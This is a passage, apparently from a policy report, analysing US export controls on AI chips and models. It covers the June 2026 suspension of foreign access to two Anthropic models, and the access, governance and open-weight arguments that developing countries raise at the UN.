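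The exceptions show that the rule was meant more to make large Indian projects depend on American approval than to keep chips out of India. It would have had little effect on poor countries. Malawi, for example, was not going to buy 50,000 H100s, and a university's order for a few hundred would not have counted toward the cap.

From the New World made the critics' strongest argument, that the paperwork would raise the cost of American AI in places like Nairobi and Jakarta while Chinese companies expanded there freely. The argument wrongly assumed that China had chips to spare, but China did have open-weight models to offer.

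The most prominent government protests came from Europe, where the European Commission objected to the different treatment of EU members and Poland complained about being placed in the middle group. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It acted amid protests from industry and from American partners and allies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Developing countries therefore escaped the cap largely because Nvidia and some rich governments also opposed it, and they could not count on that support after an attack.

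### The rules in force in December 2026

The Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations, unenforced, until 19 November 2026, when BIS formally removed most of it. The replacement has no national caps. It restores licence requirements for several dozen countries, including the Gulf states, and extends them to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Forty years after the Cray dispute, India is in neither group, so its companies can generally buy advanced chips without a licence.

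The new rule also covers remote access. A Chinese company that can't import Nvidia chips can rent them in Johor and train its model over the internet. Sellers now need a licence for any data centre in the world if they know it will provide more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of their past arrangements contestable.

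An exemption for buyers with an American parent company supports the charge of discrimination. These buyers do not need the new licences in the five countries, although their suppliers must report the sales. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can.

Washington has also been willing to allow sales of some of these chips to China. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it possible to license exports of certain chips to China, as long as shipments of a product there stayed within 50% of those to American customers. The conditions published in the Federal Register also require buyers to screen their customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. A government told that the chips are too dangerous for Brazil to buy without permission could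 reasonably ask why the United States' main rival may have them at all. Officials would answer that both countries now need a licence, but that doesn't remove the impression that trade policy is mixed up with security.

The five countries responded mildly. Singapore called itself a "trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies using it to evade other countries' laws, according to Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*. Thailand's vice minister for commerce said it had no wish to be a transhipment hub and would examine data centres more closely. Indonesia asked its industry about the likely effects. These responses don't sound much like the Non-Aligned Movement's statements, though all three countries belong to it. They had a great deal to lose because the rule could "snuff out" the region's data centre boom, according to Garekar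 (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*.

Brazil has more reason to feel singled out. BIS cited the risk of diversion to China but did not explain why Brazil was on the list. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) suggests that the most likely reason is a TikTok-linked data centre under construction at the port of Pecém. Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, points out that the licences could also affect a supercomputer that the Brazilian government wants to buy. The licence requirement is not an embargo, but it lets US officials decide whether that purchase goes ahead.

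### What governments accepted in return for chips

The Gulf states made the largest bargains. G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates, had already agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. When President Trump visited the Emirates in May 2025, the two governments announced a huge data centre campus in Abu Dhabi and discussed sales of up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. The Emirates promised to align its security rules with American ones, prevent the chips from being diverted, and finance data centres in the United States at least as large as its own.

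Chip deliveries lagged behind the announcements. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. Each authorisation exceeded what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed an entire middle-group country over three years without special approval. American export licences are confidential, so outsiders know only the outline of these requirements.

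The Gulf monarchies gave up Chinese suppliers and accepted outside scrutiny, as the Emirates had earlier when it renounced uranium enrichment in exchange for reactors. This is somewhat encouraging for an AI agreement, but the monarchies also had hundreds of billions of dollars to invest in America, and few members of the Non-Aligned Movement could make a similar offer.

Malaysia, which had less to invest, got less certainty. In July 2025 it used its Strategic Trade Act to require a permit for the export, transhipment or transit of American AI chips, with 30 days' notice. In October 2025 it signed a trade agreement with the United States that committed it to aligning with American export controls. Washington still put Malaysia on the list of five thirteen months later.

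One reason for Washington's new conditions on Malaysia was the allegation that Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had passed more than $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through subsidiaries in the region. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Malaysia's permit system had evidently not reassured American officials. But other governments have probably noticed that Malaysia accepted the earlier conditions and then faced new ones, much as buyers of nuclear technology did after 1974.

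Pax Silica gives its members even less protection, since signing its declaration does not entitle them to buy chips. Eleven months after Singapore signed, its companies needed licences. India was not invited to the founding meeting in December 2025 but signed in New Delhi in February 2026. That month India and the United States also said they would expand trade in AI chips. India probably owes its good treatment to its market and its usefulness against China, which also won it the nuclear exemption in 2008. Signing may have helped, but Singapore's experience suggests it was not enough by itself.

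### What the exporters cannot do alone

The chip-producing coalition could stop new deliveries within days of an attack, without any importing country's help. Its members would still have to cooperate to some extent, because the United States needs Taiwan's chipmakers to check who is ordering chips, and Dutch and Japanese companies to withhold the machines China would need to make its own chips.

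Refusing new sales does nothing about chips that have already been sold, and exporting countries need help from local officials to trace those. In the Megaspeed case, Indonesian officials raided the company's local subsidiary at the FBI's request and found empty server racks, which suggests that nobody had ever installed the chips there. Malaysia's trade ministry checked with customs whether imported chips had since left the country. American investigators could not have raided an office in Jakarta or opened Malaysian customs files by themselves.

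Inspectors can count the machines in a data centre without learning what they are computing, the same difficulty that American auditors found in 1998. To find out, inspectors would need the operator's records and probably some right to examine the work itself. Governments would be more reluctant to allow this than a count, because the same machines may hold tax files or medical records.

Identifying a cloud customer is harder still. The November rule depends on where the customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters, and a Chinese buyer can conceal its identity by using a shell company in a third country. Only that country's company registry, banks and police can reliably establish who owns the shell company. A seller is also liable only if it knows about the forbidden use, which gives a careless seller little reason to investigate.

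Chips already sold would be the biggest gap in chip controls after an attack. An AI chip remains useful for years and can change hands several times. Nvidia has developed software that estimates a chip's location from how long its signals take to reach the company's servers, but customers choose whether to install it. A law could require the software on new chips, but installing it on old ones would take the owner's cooperation or an order from the owner's government.

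The present rules would also do very little about the attack imagined at the start. They are meant to stop Chinese companies from training large models, so they target customers that have Chinese parent companies and rent hundreds of chips. One server with eight chips can run many of the largest open-weight models, and a terrorist group could rent one with a stolen credit card and stay far below the 12 million threshold. Catching the group would require every cloud company worldwide to verify its customers, including cloud companies that bought their chips long ago. The coalition could demand this as a condition of future sales, and companies that wanted the next generation of chips would probably agree, but those content with their old chips would have no reason to.

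### Chinese chips as another source

A government that refuses these conditions needs another supplier with chips to sell, and for now that mostly means Huawei. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910Cs, its leading chip, in 2026. On paper, a 910C is about four-fifths as fast as an H100, which Nvidia released in 2022. In June 2025, a senior American export control official told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, while some private analysts put the figure several times higher.

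Chinese companies want more chips than they can get. CSIS's *An Open Door* reports that only two of the 22 models developed exclusively by Chinese laboratories in 2025 were trained on Chinese chips, and that smugglers brought hundreds of thousands of American chips into China in 2024. The coalition's control of high-bandwidth memory also limits China's supply. China can export some chips for political effect, but it could not have replaced American supply to Southeast Asia or the Gulf at close to the planned scale.

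Huawei partly makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them, as the cluster builders of the 1990s did. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 chips and outperforms Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 system on some measures, but it uses about four times as much electricity. China has plenty of power stations, but Huawei's approach would be particularly expensive for a country as short of electricity as Kenya.

Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one, so modest supplies of Chinese chips could matter more for running models. A few thousand Ascend chips would be enough to run Chinese open-weight models for a small country's ministries and hospitals. In *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary*, Dhanani (2026) also sees India and the Gulf states offering developing countries new choices. But much of the Gulf's computing power runs on American chips, so Washington can attach conditions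 to what the Gulf states offer others.

Malaysia has already had trouble turning to Chinese chips. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced that the country would deploy 3,000 Huawei Ascend chips in a national AI project. The week before, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had warned that using such chips could break American export rules because Huawei had probably made them with American technology. The deputy minister's office withdrew the announcement within about a day. A government that needs Nvidia's chips for its larger projects can't easily threaten to buy Huawei's.

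## The June 2026 suspension of foreign access to two AI models

Chip controls work slowly because buyers keep the chips they already have, but a company that runs an AI model on its own servers can cut off its customers almost at once. In June 2026 the US government made a company do so with an order that covered nearly all foreigners.

### Eighteen days of restrictions

On 9 June the American company Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations for defence against cyberattacks.

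On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The department cited national security, after researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, a person close to the company said in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). The company could not quickly check its customers' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

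Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). The government lifted the export controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the terms. The company added a safeguard against the technique Amazon had reported and promised the US government more early access to future models for testing. It announced no new conditions for foreign users of Fable 5. Mythos 5 was still limited to the approved American organisations, and Anthropic was working with the government to extend access to partners abroad.

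The practical loss was small because customers had used Fable 5 for only three days and the order did not affect Anthropic's older models. Foreign governments worried more about the precedent, because a hospital or tax office might rely on a later model for years before losing access to it.

### An order against allies and rivals alike

The order's legal basis was weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the Commerce Department relied partly on a regulation about military intelligence in listed countries such as China, Russia and Venezuela, but restricted access for foreigners from every country. It is also doubtful that answering a question over the internet counts as exporting a model, since the user never receives the weights. American regulators had earlier treated cloud computing as a service not covered by their export rules. The company Legion Legaltech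 sued on 23 June, a week before the government lifted the controls.

These weaknesses should give foreign governments little reassurance, because a court case takes far longer than 90 minutes and Congress could quickly pass a clearer law after a real attack.

Developing countries usually complain that exporters discriminate among buyers, but this order treated Britain, India and China alike. As a result, rich allies made much the same complaint. French President Emmanuel Macron said that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was more diplomatic, praising American efforts to make AI companies act responsibly while arguing that European use of the best models was in both sides' interest.

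### India sought assurances and alternatives

India had particular reason to be annoyed. It is Anthropic's second-largest market, and the order came days after reports that Washington had allowed India access, according to The Wire's *Days After Reports of 'Allowing' India, US Govt Asks Anthropic to Suspend*.

Prime Minister Narendra Modi raised the subject on 17 June at the G7 summit in Évian, France, which he attended as a guest. In a speech published on his official website, PMIndia, he argued that no country can be secure in cyberspace unless all countries are. He therefore called for "broad and inclusive" access to the models and said the benefits of AI must reach the whole Global South. But he said "democratic nations" should have such models for cyberdefence, a criterion that would include India and exclude many other members of the Non-Aligned Movement.

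The next week, Indian officials pressed the point at a Pax Silica summit in Washington. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in India's information technology ministry, said "we can't have abrupt cutoffs" (Open Magazine, *US, India Working on Structured Framework for Safe Rollout*, 2026). He said the Americans had told him that access, "once it is provided, will not be cut off", and added, "I think that was an assurance" (South Asian Herald, 2026).

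By this account, the assurance was only an understanding and did not promise India the next model. Malaysia faced the new chip licence requirements in November even though it had signed a trade agreement.

Krishnan also said that India considers it too early to regulate AI, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Assures India AI Access Won't Be Cut Off*. This suggests that India would enter talks on binding controls as a sceptic, though its position would be hard to maintain after a mass-casualty attack.

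India's government began planning to depend less on the United States. *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* (Kumar, 2026) cites an Economic Times report that officials were drawing up a strategy for domestically controlled AI infrastructure. They asked Niti Aayog, the government's policy think tank, to find the gaps in India's existing plans. The IndiaAI Mission, which began in 2024, has a budget of 103.7 billion rupees, a little over $1 billion, and has secured more than 38,000 AI chips. Data centres in India would protect the country from a cut-off like June's only if they had a good enough model to run, and India would still have to import the chips.

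Indian business leaders disagreed about what to do:

- Mohandas Pai, a former finance chief of the software company Infosys, called for a fund of 500 billion rupees a year, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*. That is nearly five times the IndiaAI Mission's entire budget.
- Sridhar Vembu, the founder of the software company Zoho, wanted India to use open models, including Chinese ones. "Globalization is dead", he wrote, in a post that Entrepreneur India's *Anthropic Ban Sparks India Inc.’s Call for Sovereign AI* quotes.
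- Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of Infosys, and N. Chandrasekaran, the chairman of the Tata group, are among those who would rather build applications than compete with the leading models, according to Outlook Business' *US Blocks Foreign Access to Advanced AI Models*.

In *The fable lesson*, the management professor Yadav (2026) argues that India should not try to build a rival to the leading models, because it lacks the compute and a domestic chip industry would take many years to develop. India's strength is its market of about a billion internet users, which is too large for any big AI company to ignore. Yadav proposes that India use that market to bargain for access, buy from companies in several countries and develop cheaper models of its own for farming, schools and regional languages.

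This is sensible advice about spending, but it probably overstates India's leverage. Anthropic needs Indian customers, but the US government ordered the suspension without regard for the company's second-largest market. Fable 5 returned to India and Malawi on the same day, so its return is no evidence that market size helped. The assurance Krishnan described is somewhat better evidence, since a small country would have struggled to get that kind of attention.

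Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, called for international governance of AI at the G7 summit and warned that the technology could widen global inequality, according to DPL News' *Lula Warns About Digital Inequalities in the Meeting of the G7*.

### Access for "trusted partners"

At the summit's opening dinner, delegates asked US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about a possible exemption from the ban. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) cites diplomats who described a scheme to let a limited number of "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, use the models to strengthen their cyberdefences. The European Union wanted to study Mythos, which no European bank had yet received.

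The summit did not settle the matter. According to The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*, a White House official spoke only of an open line of communication with "our allies". CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners" on 26 June, but these were American companies and agencies.

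There is good reason to keep the list short, because Mythos 5 finds weaknesses in software, which helps attackers as well as defenders, and each new user is another possible source of a leak. Modi was right that poorly defended countries endanger everyone else, but giving them all the model would make it more likely to reach attackers.

Nobody has told developing countries how to qualify. The leaders of Brazil, India and Kenya were all at Évian, yet the diplomats' accounts gave no criteria that their governments could try to meet. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, asks who sets such tiers, on what published criteria, and what those excluded can do about it. Even the Australia Group publishes its guidelines and control lists. And if companies can qualify separately from countries, a Western bank's branch in Nairobi might get a model before Kenya's central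 bank does.

### The unpublished American review framework

President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June asking AI companies to give the government early access to their most capable models. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Officials completed the voluntary framework for reviewing the models in early August, and the White House decided not to publish it.

Some of the framework's contents leaked. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it provides for a 30-day government review before release and limits which of a company's employees can use the model during that time. It applies only to closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, and only if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either condition.

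The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. The think tank opposes the administration, but OpenAI's behaviour supports its argument. Two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI received approval for a broad release in July. Foreign customers had to wait for that decision, although most Americans did too.

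Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify for early access under the framework as a trusted partner. On 13 October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unresolved whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments at all. If it does, no other government could test a powerful American model before its release, even to see whether it endangered the country's own banks or power grid.

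RUSI points out that the European Union has a published law that lets its AI Office demand access to models for evaluation. A developing country could pass a similar law but would have trouble enforcing it against a company with no office and few customers there.

### Open-weight models as a substitute

A foreign user who loses access to a closed model can download an open-weight one instead, and no order to an American company can take back the downloaded copy. Many of the strongest open models come from China. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution describes "a huge overlap" between the best open models and the best Chinese ones. The American framework excludes open models, and Chinese companies have little reason to volunteer for a review in Washington.

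Anthropic's tests suggest that the June order denied foreigners very little. The company found that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could do what Fable 5 had done in the Amazon report. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the order was unnecessary, but officials at the Commerce Department's testing centre agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were very strong.

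Open models are a less complete substitute for the most dangerous work. RUSI reports that some have nearly caught up on tests of cyber skills, but that closed models keep an advantage in the hardest attacks. A ministry that drafted documents with Fable 5 could switch to a Chinese model without much difficulty, but a security team that wanted Mythos 5 could not fully replace it. Withholding a closed model therefore gains some time, perhaps months, before a comparable one is free to download.

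Limited evidence suggests that developing countries are adopting Chinese models. RUSI reports that Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded family of models on Hugging Face, the main American site for sharing them. It also says that Singapore's national AI programme builds on Qwen and that Huawei markets DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America. Malaysia chose DeepSeek for its national programme.

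Download counts do not show where users are or whether they kept using the model, and a sales campaign does not show that anyone bought the product. Singapore is also one of the world's richest countries. Governments and researchers have also started regional models, such as Latam-GPT in Latin America and UlizaLlama in Africa. The cut-off did not cause these efforts, which began before June 2026, but it gave their supporters a better argument.

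According to Axios, American officials have considered several measures against Chinese models, including letting US companies host them only if the companies guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches, putting the developers on a trade blacklist, and advising against use. These measures would work mainly through American companies or the Chinese developers, so they would not affect a ministry in Jakarta that already had the weights on its own machines.

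### What a ban on open-weight models would require

An open-weight model is easiest to stop before the company that trained it releases the weights. For many of the strongest ones, that would require the Chinese government's cooperation. China has proposed its own international AI organisation, and free models are among the most useful things it can offer developing countries, so it would want a lot in return for agreeing to stop offering them.

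To enforce a ban after a model's weights are released, websites would have to remove the files, and governments would have to pursue copies on sites in other countries. Each government would also need a law against running banned models, and cloud companies would have to check what their customers run. If a user altered the weights so that the file no longer matched the one on the banned list, inspectors would have to test what the model can do, and few developing countries have the staff to do this.

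A ban on Qwen or DeepSeek might also cover the national systems built on them in Singapore and Malaysia. Both governments would then have to replace those systems, and the obvious replacement would be a closed American model. The June order made that option much less attractive by showing that Washington could switch off such a model within hours.

A narrower ban could apply only to new models above some level of capability. Governments would accept this more easily because nothing they already used would become illegal. Pakistan accepted resolution 1540 partly because it applied only to future conduct. But a narrower ban would leave the attackers' model in circulation, which might not satisfy voters who had just watched thousands of people die.

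### How far the episode predicts behaviour after an attack

The June order imposed no obligations on foreign governments, such as passing laws, admitting inspectors or deleting files. Their reactions therefore show how they respond to losing a supplier, but they are weak evidence of whether those governments would accept such obligations.

In June, one government acted alone over a possible misuse that had killed nobody, and it relented after eighteen days. If thousands of people died, European leaders would probably help write the restrictions instead of protesting against them. Developing countries would then lose the rich allies who had shared their complaints about the June order and the earlier cap on chips. Their own citizens might also want the models switched off.

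A longer cut-off could reverse some of that sympathy. In June, Fable 5 was too new for anyone to have built anything important on it. If hospitals and banks lost a model they had relied on for two years, the harm would grow each month while memories of the attack faded. Governments might accept an emergency shutdown but object strongly if it became permanent.

India asked to be among the trusted countries while preparing to manage without American models. This combination seems the most likely response to recur, because it did not depend on how serious the danger was. Other governments with enough money would probably do the same, and poorer ones would turn to models they could download. Any government offered American models in return for accepting controls would also have good reason to ask for advance notice of a cut-off, or for a copy of the weights stored within its borders.

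## What developing countries ask for in AI negotiations

In September 2026, three months after the American order, 128 of the 194 speeches in the UN General Assembly's annual debate mentioned AI. Four years earlier, only five delegations had mentioned it, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

The Security Council also held high-level meetings on AI in September 2025, under South Korea's presidency, and on 23 September 2026, under France's. These meetings are a fairly good guide to what governments might ask for after an attack, because the speakers were discussing AI as a threat to peace. Developing countries asked for access to the technology, a say in the rules, help building their own capacity, and protection from AI controlled by others. These requests partly conflict, because the restrictions needed for protection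 also limit access.

### Access for development

Speaking for India, George (2025) told the UN Security Council that "access to technologies for developmental uses must not be restricted" and warned against stigmatising technologies (*UNSC Open Debate on ‘Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security’*).

George's principle protects certain uses, but chips and models have both civilian and military uses, so someone must judge what a buyer intends. The principle leaves open who that is, as does Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India accepts limits on military AI, and George said the country supports collective efforts to regulate it. Neither the principle nor those limits would clearly cover a terrorist attack that used a civilian model.

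Pakistan has made the argument for longer. In May 2024 its deputy ambassador asked the Council for the removal of "all undue restrictions" on new technologies in general, according to Arab News' *Pakistan calls for removal of technology restrictions to aid developing nations* (2024). Pakistan has a direct interest because American export controls limit the dual-use technology it can buy. In September 2025 its defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, extended the argument to AI, saying in a speech that it must not become a tool of coercion or "technological monopoly" (Dawn, *Pakistan calls for AI to be regulated under UN charter*, 2025).

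By the 2026 meeting, some people in the AI industry were calling for slower development of the most advanced models. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, warned that this could become a new form of gatekeeping. He argued that a safety agenda could turn into a strategy of technological exclusion if a few countries set the pace while restrictions held the others back (Geo News, *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion*, 2026).

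Whether Dar's objection applies to an AI slowdown depends on the restrictions that come with it. A slowdown alone would probably help Pakistan, since a country that is behind can catch up while the leaders move more slowly. It would hurt Pakistan if the leaders also stopped selling chips, or if the rules barred other countries from building what the leaders already had. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's cut-off date created that kind of bar for nuclear weapons.

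Dar did support some limits on AI. In the same speech, he said humans must keep control over the speed and nature of AI's future capabilities and called for "guardrails, regulations and governance frameworks", according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan warns against AI-driven inequality* (2026).

### A say in the rules

At the same meeting, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, said that developing countries "cannot be reduced to the role of mere users". She argued that they should not simply receive standards and norms they had too little part in creating. Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes her and reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for developing countries to have an equal voice. Dar said that everyone would bear the risks of uncontrolled AI, so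 the decisions could not belong to "a handful of companies or capitals".

India and Pakistan both want decisions about AI made outside the Security Council. George said that arms control belongs in inclusive forums and mentioned the UN Disarmament Commission and the General Assembly, where every country has a seat. At another Council debate in November 2026, Pakistan's ambassador asked for "representative and inclusive forums with universal participation", according to Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026). Both governments told the Council in 2004 that it should not legislate for the world, and they would probably raise the same objection to a binding resolution on AI.

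The General Assembly created one such forum in August 2025, when it set up an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an independent scientific panel. The next month, Guterres told the Council that together they would "provide every country a seat at the table" (United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025)). Governments held the first Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, and the Group of 77 used it to press for a wider say in the rules.

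Developing countries have an equal voice in the Dialogue, but it cannot adopt binding rules and its mandate covers only non-military AI. The UN Security Council can adopt binding rules, but it has only fifteen members, five of which hold vetoes.

Britain has suggested the G20 as another venue. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the UN Security Council that Britain would put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027 and seek a single set of global standards (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). India, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa would take part directly in G20 talks. The Democratic Republic of Congo would be represented only through the African Union's shared seat, and Pakistan would have no seat.

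### Help in building capacity

Algeria's foreign minister told the Council in 2025 that internet coverage in Africa was 38%, compared with a global average above 68% (United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*). According to the Stimson Center, Algeria also pointed to a lack of digital regulation across Africa. A government without a basic law on data centres would need help both to carry out AI controls and to benefit from AI.

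At the same meeting Guterres called for equitable access to AI tools, computing power and training, and asked governments to support voluntary options for financing this. The assistance that resolution 1540 invited rich countries to offer in 2004 was also voluntary, and poor countries have good reason to ask for firmer promises this time.

Yejin Choi, a Stanford computer scientist who briefed the Council, wanted shared computing facilities for countries that would otherwise go without. She also urged researchers to design smaller models that need less data and computing power. Such models would suit a university in Freetown, but they would also weaken limits on compute, because an attacker could run them on ordinary machines.

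Estimates of how much developing countries could gain from AI vary widely. The Reuters story cites the World Bank as saying that AI could give them a century's worth of development within a decade if they close gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills. It also cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could raise sub-Saharan Africa's output by about 4% over ten years under the right conditions. The IMF estimate may prove too low given how quickly AI has improved. But both estimates depend on conditions that access to chips alone would not meet.

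India made wider access to AI the theme of the AI summit it hosted in New Delhi in February 2026, the first in the series held in a developing country. The United States and China both endorsed the summit's declaration, which included a voluntary charter on spreading access to basic AI resources but did not require any government to lift an export control.

### Developing countries that want stricter rules

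Several developing countries have asked for more control over AI:

- **Sierra Leone:** Its foreign minister, Musa Timothy Kabba, told the Council in 2025 that Africa had suffered after every critical invention, and gave gunpowder as an example. He wanted a global framework to limit the harm from "a few countries and private companies wielding such immense power".
- **Panama:** Its foreign minister called urgently for international regulation of how AI is developed and deployed. He asked for equal access in the same breath.
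- **Brazil:** President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva told the General Assembly in 2026 that failing to regulate AI and the big technology companies would be "an unforgivable historical omission" (Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026)).
- **Pakistan:** Asif wanted a ban on applications without meaningful human control. In November 2026 his government added that nobody should ever use AI to target the systems that command nuclear weapons.

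Yemen came closest to raising the possibility of a terrorist attack using AI. Its vice-president, Aidarous al-Zubaidi, warned in 2025 that if terrorists obtained AI, the world might face an escalation it could not control. He was thinking of the Houthis, who had used advanced technology against ships in the Red Sea.

These speeches show that many developing countries don't see AI safety as a rich country's excuse. But the rules these countries propose would mainly restrain American and Chinese companies and the larger armies. A ban on open-weight models would also restrain Sierra Leone's own universities, and a licensing law for data centres would occupy its few qualified officials. A government's support for regulating powerful AI companies is therefore weak evidence that it would accept controls on itself.

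Developing countries would find a narrower agreement easier to accept. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested to the Council in 2026 that countries start with rules they could all support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. No developing country would lose anything legitimate under such a ban. But it would add little, because the Biological Weapons Convention and resolution 1540 already forbid the weapons and terrorists ignore both.

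### The American answer

The United States has rejected global governance of AI at each of these meetings. In 2025 its representative told the Council that it opposed "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control". In September 2026 President Trump told the General Assembly that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Council that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Kratsios offered America's "allies and partners" a share in the benefits but did not say how a country could become an ally or partner.

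The absence of global AI governance may appeal to governments that fear technology denial, because it spares them global restrictions. But developing countries still face US export rules, and they have no say in them. When Brazil needs permission to buy chips for a supercomputer, it has to ask Washington, and it has no international body to appeal to.

At the Pax Silica summit in Washington on 25 June 2026, the American official Jacob Helberg presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity and said that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction" (IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026)). His statement conflicted with the order, still in force that day, that kept foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models.

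Helberg also argued against trying to build every layer of the technology at home. He preferred "innovation sovereignty", by which he meant the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs through partnerships. This is reasonable economic advice for most countries, since few could ever make their own advanced chips, but following it meant trusting a partner that had just cut them off.

### China's answer and its new organisation

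China presents itself as the defender of access to AI. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council in September 2026 that every country has the right to choose AI technology, products and services according to its needs and the market. He criticised exclusive "small circles" that force countries to take sides, and said AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people (Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026)). Fu named no country, but his description of small circles fits Pax Silica well.

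The right to choose a supplier would have covered Malaysia's abandoned plan to use Huawei chips, but it would not have helped a country that wanted Nvidia's chips and could not get a licence, because it does not oblige anyone to sell. China would not want an obligation to sell either, since its own companies are short of chips.

Fu also called for firm action against terrorists who misuse AI, and for the UN to be the main channel for governing the technology. China is not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). That makes it easier for developing countries to work with China than with the United States on AI oversight. But nobody has yet tested China's support for oversight by proposing to restrict the open-weight models that its companies give away.

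In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization and promised to share Chinese experience and products, especially with developing countries. In September 2026 Fu told the Council that the organisation now existed and was based in Shanghai. He called it the first intergovernmental organisation for AI and invited more countries to join. Pakistan is a founding member, and Dar praised the organisation as a concrete step towards AI "for good, and for all".

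China describes its approach to AI cooperation as one of openness, open-source development and shared benefits, and Fu did so again in a speech that China Daily (2026) reported in August. Those principles suit a government that wants free models, but they include no commitment to provide chips, electricity or money. Membership also offers Pakistan a place among the founders of an institution, which the supplier groups never gave it.

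Russia took a different position from China. Its deputy ambassador told the 2026 meeting that states should decide on controls nationally and that any dialogue should work by consensus (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*). Two of the five countries with a veto therefore opposed giving an international body control of AI, and neither is a developing country complaining of technology denial.

### How many governments vote for the denial argument

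Votes are somewhat better evidence of developing countries' positions than speeches, since a government can speak in favour of access without risking anything or saying whose export controls are at fault. In 2021 China put forward a General Assembly resolution on the peaceful uses of technology and international security. It covers technology in general and expresses concern about undue restrictions on exports to developing countries. Western governments objected that it cast doubt on legitimate export controls.

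The Assembly adopted the nonbinding resolution in December 2021 by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. It adopted another nonbinding version in 2022, again over Western opposition.

The seventy-eight votes in favour came from only about 40% of the UN's members. Even if all of them except China's had come from the Non-Aligned Movement, more than forty of the Movement's members would not have voted in favour. India, a member, abstained, although four years later it told the Council that access must not be restricted.

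Some governments that abstained probably agreed with the complaint but did not want to side with China against their main suppliers. Others may have abstained because they had adopted the suppliers' control lists themselves. The first vote came ten months before the United States restricted AI chips, so it can't reflect any anger about those restrictions.

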